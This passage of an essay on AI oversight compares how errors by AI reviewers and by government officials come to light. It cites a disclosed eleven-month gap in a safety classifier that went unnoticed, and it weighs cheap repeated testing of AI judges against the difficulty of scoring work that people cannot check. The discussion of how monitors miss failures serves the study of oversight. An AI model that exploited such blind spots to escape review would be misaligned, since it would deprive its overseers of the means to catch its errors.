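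Finally, there may be nobody to complain, because the victim of an AI system's mistake may never find out about it, whereas a denied claimant knows about the denial. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (software that screens for prohibited content) that it had not noticed earlier. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. The closest counterparts to such errors in government are wrongful grants and bad patents, which applicants have no reason to appeal. Agencies can find those errors only by looking for them, and the same is true of most errors by AI overseers.

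AI systems are easier to test than officials in other ways. A developer can run the same case a thousand times, change one fact, or erase the system's memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a person. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges and 507 from people. At Cloudflare's median cost of $0.98 per review, 1,000 reviews of code with planted bugs would cost about $1,000. Colorado's trial needed eight adjudicators to produce 788 drafts.

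Because testing is cheap, a developer can also search old records again after discovering a fault, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts. But the developer has to repeat the tests when the model changes, and must know the right answers to score them. Tests are therefore hardest to run on work that people can't already check, which is where they most need an assistant.
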